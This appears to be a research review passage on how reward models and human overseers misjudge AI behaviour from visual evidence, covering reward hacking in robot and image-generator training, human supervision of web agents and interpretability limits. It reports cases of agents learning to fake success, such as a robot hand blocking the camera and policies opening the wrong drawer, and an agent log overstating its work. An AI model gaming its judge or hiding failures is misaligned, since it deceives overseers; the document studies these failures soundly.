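P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values the person expects videos A and B to have, given what is visible, and β measures how reliably the person picks the one with the higher value. If the videos look the same, V_A and V_B are equal and the person has a 50% chance of picking either one. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model would therefore learn only how good the behaviour looks.

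If an agent trained this way falls short of the best possible behaviour, it must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means that people overestimate its results more than they would overestimate the ideal agent's, as when a software assistant hides its error messages. Overjustification means that the agent gives up some real performance to make a good impression. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. The problem would disappear if people knew exactly how the agent behaved, though Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Someone who knew that the robot only hovered, for example, would score the picture 0.

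A judge can also score the wrong cue when the decisive evidence is in plain view. One way to distinguish this problem from missing evidence is to show the same images to careful people. If they can't tell success from failure either, the evidence is missing and another camera may help. If they can, the judge is using the images differently from a person, and a better view may not help.

### The hand in front of the object

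The best-known case involved human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips and trained a reward model to predict their choices. People typically answered in three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers removed a penalty for large torques (twisting forces) from their simulated robot tasks, because people can't see torque in a video.

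OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the raters' single viewpoint. The option to say "unable to compare" would not have helped much, because raters who think they see a grasp have no reason to use it.

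The main problem in this case was a poor viewpoint. Someone standing beside the robot would have seen the gap, and a reward model using the same camera might also have been fooled. The lines suggest that people had trouble using whatever depth information the original picture contained, and a machine that measured sizes precisely might have done better. But OpenAI doesn't report comparing people with a machine on these images, so the case is not evidence that the two see differently.

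Machine judges can be fooled in a similar way. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose video reward models to train models that generate videos of robots at work. Some videos hid physical defects behind blur, shadows or foreground objects, and one of these still scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Others avoided mistakes by showing hardly any movement. Li and colleagues propose a judge that gives no credit when it can't verify something essential to the task. This removes the incentive to hide failures, but it also gives no credit to a robot that does the job out of view. Training would then favour working in front of the camera even when that is slower, which is a mild form of overjustification.

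### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge that scored the wrong cue. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that receives the instruction and eight frames of video and estimates the probability of success. The researchers used the simulator, which Robometer could not access, to measure what really happened. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened by more than 20 millimetres.

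Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also ran the trained policies (the programs that control the robot) on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each row below. The last row shows results for a repair explained later.

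| Source of the reward | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect in simulation, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. In the physical tests, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than policies trained on true completion, but this estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

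### Why the usual checks passed

Developers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures, and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Its AUC was 0.850, which means that a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures in 512 attempts before training, only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Robometer's AUC was 0.914 for successes against the other 352 failures, and 0.539, barely better than guessing, for successes against wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is a weighted average:

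(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The success rate rose because both outcomes replaced attempts that had achieved very little. Training of this kind usually maximises the score while penalising changes from the original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by exp(strength × score) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The average scores before training were 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and about 0.18 for other failures. With a strength of 2, and treating every attempt of one kind as having the average score, the shares change as follows:

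- Right drawer: from 17% to 30%
- Wrong drawer: from 14% to 23%
- Other failures: from 69% to 47%

Training can therefore make wrong-drawer attempts more common even if Robometer doesn't score them above correct ones, as long as they score higher than the attempts they replace. Much stronger optimisation favours the attempts with the very highest scores. In a restricted version of the experiment where those were wrong-drawer attempts, they became dominant and success fell. A developer would have noticed that decline, but not the milder failure.

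### Predicting the mistake in advance

Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a task that required the robot to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers therefore predicted that training would encourage the policy to stack a nearly red decoy when it was in that position.

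In that placement, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, training eliminated the mistake and raised success to 88%. Training also eliminated the mistake in a third set-up, where the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes blue. This happened because Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot stacked in that set-up. The researchers had predicted both results. Success and failure in the swapped placements look much alike except for which cube is where, so the results are strong evidence that position was a misleading cue.

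It also gives developers a check to run before training. They let the original policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. The researchers tried this check on nine studies and it was correct in all of them. They had made seven of the predictions before training. Where no simulator can label the attempts, they suggest that a person could do it by watching the videos.

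If people can label the videos, the videos show enough to judge the attempts, and the viewpoint isn't the cause of the error. The drawer task is a clearer example than the one with two similar reds, which a person might also confuse. But it's uncertain how much of Robometer's error is visual. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It may correctly detect which drawer moved but fail to connect that with the words "upper" and "middle". Its judgment differs from a person's either way, but better vision would fix the error only if the error is visual.

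The researchers fixed the problem by changing the images, without changing Robometer. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score those. A robot that had opened the upper drawer now appeared to have done nothing. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and stacks with the wrong object disappeared. A simpler fix, giving no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The image method requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policy also worked on the physical robot.

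### When the camera misses the decisive moment

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose vision–language models, on a benchmark built from 1,117 videos of real robots. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt, and annotators marked whether each view showed enough to judge the task. This let the researchers compare a good view with a poor view of the same events.

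The evaluators had to judge whether the robot was getting closer to completing the task or further from it. The table gives their F1 score averaged over the two directions, where 1 is perfect. About nine in ten changes were advances, so a program that always answered "advancing" would score about 0.47.

| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
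| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Reduced views lowered nearly every evaluator's score, but most of the scores were already poor. Viewpoint is part of the problem, because all five specialised models that could take several cameras as separate inputs did better with a poor view plus two others than with one sufficient view alone.

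Some views showed nothing of the task. Most models that compared two moments at a time still reported progress. General-purpose models that received the whole sequence gave nearly constant answers, which was arguably the right response, although it counted as an error in the scoring. No evaluator had a way to report insufficient evidence. The general-purpose models answered fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show that they would fail to do so if they had the option.

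That option matters because a judge forced to guess can reward a robot for hiding the outcome. Suppose the judge scores a visible success 1, a visible failure 0 and an unseen outcome 0.5. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.3 in full view and 0.5 with the camera blocked, so training would teach it to block the camera. If the judge can answer "unknown", the developers can check another camera, ask a person or withhold credit. A low score can't replace that answer, because developers couldn't tell an unseen success from a visible failure.

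The benchmark includes other mistakes like the wrong drawer, in which a robot puts an object in the wrong place. General-purpose models detected when a robot dropped something, but were barely more likely to report a setback after a wrong placement than at any other time. Specialised models did better but still missed at least half of these errors. Liang and colleagues suggest that wrong placements are harder to detect because, unlike drops, they look like progress unless the evaluator checks them against the instruction.

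The same judges can still be useful for choosing among finished attempts. When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice as many fully completed ones as a random selection. Training requires a better judge than selection does, because the robot keeps producing new behaviour that exploits the judge's errors.

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found that three leading reward models overrated real robot behaviour that people would reject, including unsafe actions and shortcuts that only resembled completing the task. Showing the models videos of failures as examples brought their scores closer to human preferences. However, if the human evaluators watched the robots in person, they may have seen things that the videos missed, which would explain some of the disagreement.

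### Image generators trained on human preferences

Image generators avoid this ambiguity because the image is their entire output, so a person and a reward model can evaluate exactly the same pixels. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, still occurs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it in this setting as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

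In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards. One was HPS, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. HPS scores rose as the pictures became garish and unrealistic. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

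The researchers then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people had marked as free of such errors and one that contained them. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs (53%, close to chance). Another model, ImageReward, did so in 133 pairs, and a model that rates aesthetic quality did so in only 84. The errors were visible to the people who labelled them, so viewpoint can't explain these results. But HPS predicts overall preference, and some people may prefer an attractive picture with a malformed hand to a dull one without. The test shows that these scores don't reliably detect structural errors, but it is weaker evidence that the models can't see them.

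Training on more human votes helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made each. When they trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell. At its best, the trained generator won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged those comparisons, so that figure isn't direct evidence of what people prefer.

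Adding rewards for following the prompt raised the figure to 64.2%, but the generator still put garbled text in pictures that should have had none and made storybook illustrations look photographic. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite drift, towards anime, as well as unrequested people in the images. The opposite drifts suggest that each reward model has its own quirks, although they could also reflect the tastes of the people whose votes trained it.

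Ban and colleagues wrote detectors for the garbled text and the photographic look. When a detector found a fault, it cancelled any positive preference reward for that picture. They did not reward pictures for passing, since that would have given the generator another score to exploit. A version that rewarded passing won 52.6% of comparisons with the original, while the version that only cancelled rewards won 63.5%. The cancelling version was no better overall than the generator trained without detectors, but averaging the parameters of the two raised the win rate to 66.0%.

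People on Arena preferred the result too. Its rating was 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of votes between the two. The detectors covered only the two faults that the researchers found by reviewing 205 of the generator's failures, and both were plainly visible.

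## People supervising agents and reading explanations of vision models

A model's use of the wrong cue is harder to notice than garbled text in a picture, because the result may look fine. If an agent buys the cheapest bouquet because it was at the top left of the page, a person watching sees a sensible purchase and has no reason to suspect that the agent chose by position. The problem becomes visible only when the cheapest bouquet is somewhere else on the page.

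An overseer can look for such cues by watching what an agent does or by reading an explanation of how a model reached its answer. Researchers have tested how well people do both.

### Watching an agent shop

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites modelled on shops, social media and video services, each with one dark pattern, and first ran six agents on these sites. Four agents combined a general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with software that controls a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial agents made for this kind of work.

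All six agents avoided the designs that relied on urgency, guilt, popularity or a visually prominent option, but in their written reasoning, none identified the dark pattern in more than six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o avoided an emotional appeal because it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price", a rule that works only when the first item is a good one. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but neither unticked it.

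The researchers then recruited 22 people, without telling them that the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, the most robust of the agents, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recorded video of Operator at work, which they could pause, let run to approve its actions, or skip to object. The table shows how often participants avoided each dark pattern for which supervision made a difference.

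| Dark pattern | Operator on its own | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults (box already ticked) | Asked the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Asked the user | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of data | Asked the user | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Asked the user | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration (account seems compulsory) | Asked the user | 40.0% | 25.0% |
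| Extra item slipped into the cart | Avoided | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Bait and switch | Avoided | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Emotional manipulation | Avoided | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Nagging | Avoided | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Visual emphasis on one option | Avoided | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Scarcity and popularity claims | Avoided | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Social proof | Avoided | 100.0% | 90.9% |

With supervision, avoidance rose for ten dark patterns, dropped for two and stayed at 100% for four (added steps, choice overload, urgency and shaming). The average over all 16 rose from 72% to 85%. These figures contradict Tran's statement in *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a university news article about the study, that people fell for dark patterns more often when supervising. However, each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people, and the drop for social proof amounts to a difference of one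 person.

The supervisors' contribution is less clear. Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 traps alone in the earlier test. If the recordings matched those runs, a supervisor on those 11 tasks only had to let the video play. On the other five, Operator stopped to ask, and the person's decision mattered. Average avoidance on those five rose from 33% to 54%. Some of that gain came from people who rejected the agent's work because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They did not necessarily identify the trap. Supervisors could also skip a video without consequence, while a real shopper who stops the agent has to finish the purchase some other way.

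People also reported noticing less when they supervised an agent. They said they had noticed no dark pattern after 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. If these percentages cover all 176 answers in each condition, the difference is about 12 answers and could be chance. The interviews make it more believable that people noticed less when supervising, because several had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One person accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised that the bags might be too small.

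Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. This may be the study's most worrying result for whether people would notice an agent responding to an unfamiliar cue, because a person who supplies a human reason for each action will rarely suspect a non-human one.

### Newer studies of supervision

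The agents in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents are much more capable, but studies published in 2026 still find that people have trouble catching their mistakes. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much.

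*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that displays its steps alongside screenshots. Twelve people used it for tasks such as listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. Five of the ten completed attempts at that task gave a wrong result. In most of these, the agent had not scrolled through the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. In another task, one person believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a cart, although the browser showed only two.

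The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, they found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations). Accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Across the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. The sample was very small, but more confidence with little gain in accuracy is a bad sign for explanations in general.

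None of these studies isolates a visual cue. An agent may stop scrolling because of a planning problem rather than a visual one, and a person may fail to notice because they are bored.

### What explanations of vision models look like

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if one pixel changed slightly:

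relevance of a pixel = |change in score / small change in that pixel|

Other methods average this over several noisy copies of the image, or cover random parts of the image and record how the score changes.

A heat map shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not which property of that part. The map may highlight much the same area whether the model recognises a cat by the texture of its fur or by its shape. Heat maps are therefore better for finding out that a model relied on a misleading object in the corner of a picture than for finding out whether it relied on shape or texture.

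A different kind of explanation describes a single unit, one of the many elements in a network that respond to patterns in the image. Researchers can search photographs for those that activate the unit most strongly. If the top photographs all contain wheels, the unit may be a wheel detector. Researchers can also start from noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds strongly, a method called feature visualisation. The resulting images are often strange, and people have to guess what they have in common.

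### Searching for a cue that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious cue to someone who does not already suspect it. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every image of one class. They confirmed that the networks trained on these sets relied on the added cue.

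The researchers scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the network that relied on the tag, so people could use the maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. But the methods also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on a network that ignored the tag, so a person who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

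Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also have only X-rays without it. For these images, three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the flawed and the sound network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. The maps may therefore carry some information about the flaw, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But an engineer with only one network has no sound version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps would not show what the cue is.

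Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Besides heat maps, the study tested concept scores, which estimate how much a user-chosen concept affects an answer, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

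| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, but people did not clearly reject it. Showing them influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so the images seem to have made people warier in general. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, so the scores would not reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

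### Are better models easier to understand?

A larger or more human-like model might be easier for people to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 units from nine models, the largest with 89 million parameters. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

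People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were synthetic images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest in the comparison. Models whose mistakes were more like people's were no easier to interpret.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's responses. When the researchers repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. So a person can form an idea of a unit from the images that activate it most strongly and still be unable to predict how it responds to more ordinary ones.

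Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this test. People can sometimes answer by elimination, for example by working out that a unit does not respond to corn. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, people still answered correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer in the original study (83% against 80%), but it was only 23 points above its baseline, compared with 27 for the transformer.

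Colin and colleagues therefore used tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong option. They also stopped testing single units, which often respond to several unrelated things, and instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into a few features at a time from a list of thousands. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly and heat maps of where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The results cover 377 people and six vision transformers.

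On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the standard transformer trained on labels scored 86. Four general-purpose image encoders, which learned from captions or without labels, scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although it had the lowest score and their descriptions agreed with one another least.

People could locate a model's features more easily when the model agreed with them about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (a correlation of 0.84). Whether the model used the same image regions as people did not predict this (0.14). This is plausible, because a model can use the right part of a picture and still encode something there that people would never think of.

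But each correlation is based on only six models. The approximate 95% interval is −0.76 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.14, and 0.09 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.84. These intervals overlap too much to establish that broad similarity matters more than attention to the same regions. On a second set of similarity judgments, the correlation was 0.71 and not statistically significant. The strongest predictor was how concentrated a feature's response was within the image (0.91), which may simply mean that people find it easier to describe something they can point to.

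### Changing one thing and running the model again

One objection is that differences between human and machine vision matter little, because an overseer doesn't need to see as the model sees. For example, an overseer can swap two bouquets and rerun an agent to find out whether it chooses them by position. Such counterfactual tests compare a model's behavior in two situations that differ in one respect. They require no access to the model's internals and can reveal when a right answer depends on the wrong cue.

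Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind to establish which of their networks were flawed. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not put in the class associated with it. They then added the cue and measured the share of images that the network moved to that class. If adding the hospital tag made the network reclassify 90 out of 100 X-rays of older children as "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. Flawed networks scored above 0.85 and sound ones below 0.1, a much clearer separation than their participants achieved with explanations.

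The method also works on agents. When Cuvin and colleagues ran their tasks without the dark patterns, leading agents completed over 99% of the tasks and never ended up with the manipulated outcome, so the dark patterns had caused the failures. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs clean charts with misleading ones and keeps the rest of the task the same, to measure whether the chart changes what the agent does.

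Testing can replace intuition when someone has a particular cue in mind, but somebody has to think of the cue first, and people are least likely to think of the ones they ignore themselves. The number of tests also grows quickly when cues are tested in combination. Checking 20 cues one at a time takes 20 comparisons, and checking every pair takes another 190.

Weak effects require many repetitions too. If a cue changes an agent's choice in a share q of cases, the chance of seeing at least one change in n comparisons is:

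1 − (1 − q)^n

If a cue changes an agent's choice 5% of the time, 20 comparisons have a 64% chance of showing at least one change, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%. Agents also vary from run to run, so the tester has to run the same page twice to learn how often the choice changes when the page is the same. A person still has to decide whether a change is a fault, because an agent that switches bouquets when the price changes is working correctly.

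Users are unlikely to run counterfactual tests on agents themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks. They readily identified visible failures but often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks but not the ones that would have exposed the defect. Purchases and car journeys are also harder to rerun than programs, so these tests mostly have to happen before release, on copies of websites or in simulators.

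Developers can automate much of this testing, and explanations can help them choose what to test. A heat map that highlights a hospital tag is only weak evidence that the model relies on the tag, because such maps often raise false alarms, but adding the tag to other X-rays would soon show whether it does. The blurred background is harder to detect, because the heat maps did not reliably reveal it and a tester would have to think of blurring the images.

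## Attempts to make models see more as people do

Besides testing for misleading cues, developers can try to change which cues a model uses. One early attempt trained models on photographs altered to look like paintings. Later methods use data about how people see, such as which parts of a photograph they rely on or which pictures look alike to them. Others change the learning task without using human judgements, or weaken one misleading cue at a time.

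### Training on the regions people use

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from the online game ClickMe. A player uncovers parts of a photograph until a network can name the object, so the player has a reason to choose the most informative parts. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. The researchers' "neural harmonizer" adds a term to the usual loss:

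loss = classification loss + λ × difference between the model's map and the human map

The model's map shows how strongly each pixel affects the model's answer. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur, and λ sets the weight given to how well they match.

The researchers scored each network by dividing its correlation with the human maps by the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players (0.66). The best of 84 ordinary networks scored 38%. Half of the networks did no better than using the average human map for every picture, which mostly marks the centre. Harmonizing raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. Three convolutional networks also became more human-like, although one, EfficientNet, barely gained in accuracy.

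A high score on these maps partly reflects training to match them, so a second test is more informative. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of each picture's most important pixels and gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently. However, the method controls only where a model finds its evidence, so a harmonized model could concentrate on a cat's face but recognise the cat by its fur. The method also needs many human maps, and Fel and colleagues suspect that a model as large as CLIP would need more than ClickMe provides.

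### Training on which pictures people find alike

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, adjusted the numbers that a network computes for each image to fit 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about photographs of 1,854 objects. They left the network itself alone and trained a linear transformation of its output. If S_ab is the similarity between images a and b, the model's probability of pairing them and leaving out c is:

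P = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Training raises this probability for the pairs that people chose. When the researchers applied only this training to a large CLIP model, its agreement with people rose from 47% to 60% (guessing gives 33%), but its average accuracy at learning new categories from five examples each fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. People's choices among random objects mostly reflect broad categories, and the transformation lost finer distinctions in fitting those choices. Only 12% of images had the same nearest neighbour afterwards.

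The researchers' solution, gLocal, adds a second loss that penalises changes in which images are close together. With it, 76% of images kept their nearest neighbour, agreement with people stayed at about 60%, and accuracy on the new categories rose to 69.9%. The method did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet labels, perhaps because those networks lack some of the concepts people use.

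For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues collected judgements about finer similarities, such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of items. People saw a computer-generated picture and two variations of it, and chose the variation that looked more like the original. According to *DiffSim* (2024), the dataset has 20,019 of these sets of three pictures. An MIT thesis on the project, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, found that the resulting similarity measure depends heavily on foreground objects and what they are, but also responds to colour and layout.

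*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on a task none of them was designed for. Ten people saw photographs for a tenth of a second each while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A program then used the recordings and an image encoder to identify which of 200 photographs a person had seen. DreamSim training raised the program's accuracy by up to 21 percentage points (from 21% to 42% with DINOv2), while gLocal and harmonized encoders did about as well as the originals. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that such a brief view mainly captures early impressions, which DreamSim's judgements reflect better. When they tested the program on people whose recordings it had not been trained on, DreamSim training improved accuracy with DINOv2 by only about one point.

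A model can become more human-like in one respect but not in another, so anyone trying to make it more human-like has to choose which human judgements to copy.

### From dog breeds to animals

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes the most ambitious of these projects. Networks usually represent two breeds of dog as similar, but are much less consistent about broader relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar.

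The 1,854 photographs with human judgements are too few to retrain a large network, so the researchers used them to train a "teacher" that could judge many more:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to an existing image encoder, much as in gLocal. Its target was an estimate of how likely people were to choose each pair, which preserves information about how uncertain they were.
2. They applied this teacher to ImageNet and grouped the photographs into broad clusters.
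3. They drew sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave a probability that each pair was the most similar.
4. They fine-tuned other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

If the teacher gives a pair the probability p and the student gives it q, the student's loss on a set of three photographs is:

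loss = Σ p × ln(p / q)

If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of zero, and one that gives each pair a third has a loss of about 0.49. The student therefore learns which photograph is the odd one out and how close the decision was.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people for three kinds of image sets. Some sets mixed very different categories, some contained only one category, and some had two images from one category and one from another. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people.

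| Kind of set | Before | After | One person against the majority of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The improvement was largest for very different categories, where the students predicted the majority's choice better than an individual person did. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On these sets, its correlation with people's response times rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading vision–language model in 2025, did at most slightly better than the best original encoder and much worse than the students.

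The gains extended beyond similarity judgements. When the students learned new categories from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the students also improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. These results are good evidence that human categories help models generalise, but weaker evidence that the models use the same cues as people, because a network could learn to group lizards with other animals and still recognise a lizard by its scales. The researchers also note that their models ignore context and that judgements may vary between people and cultures.

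### Changing what the model has to learn

Some models become more human-like without any data from people. VGGT is a vision transformer that learns to predict, from several images of a scene taken from different positions, where each camera was and how far away everything is. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT on sets of three images, two showing the same object from different angles and one showing a different object. The task was to find the image of the different object.

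VGGT also estimates its confidence in each depth prediction, and this confidence is higher when two images show the same thing. The researchers therefore ran it on every pair of images and chose the image whose pairings had the lowest confidence as the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0%, more than 300 people scored 78.9%, and DINOv2 scored 28.5%. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant.

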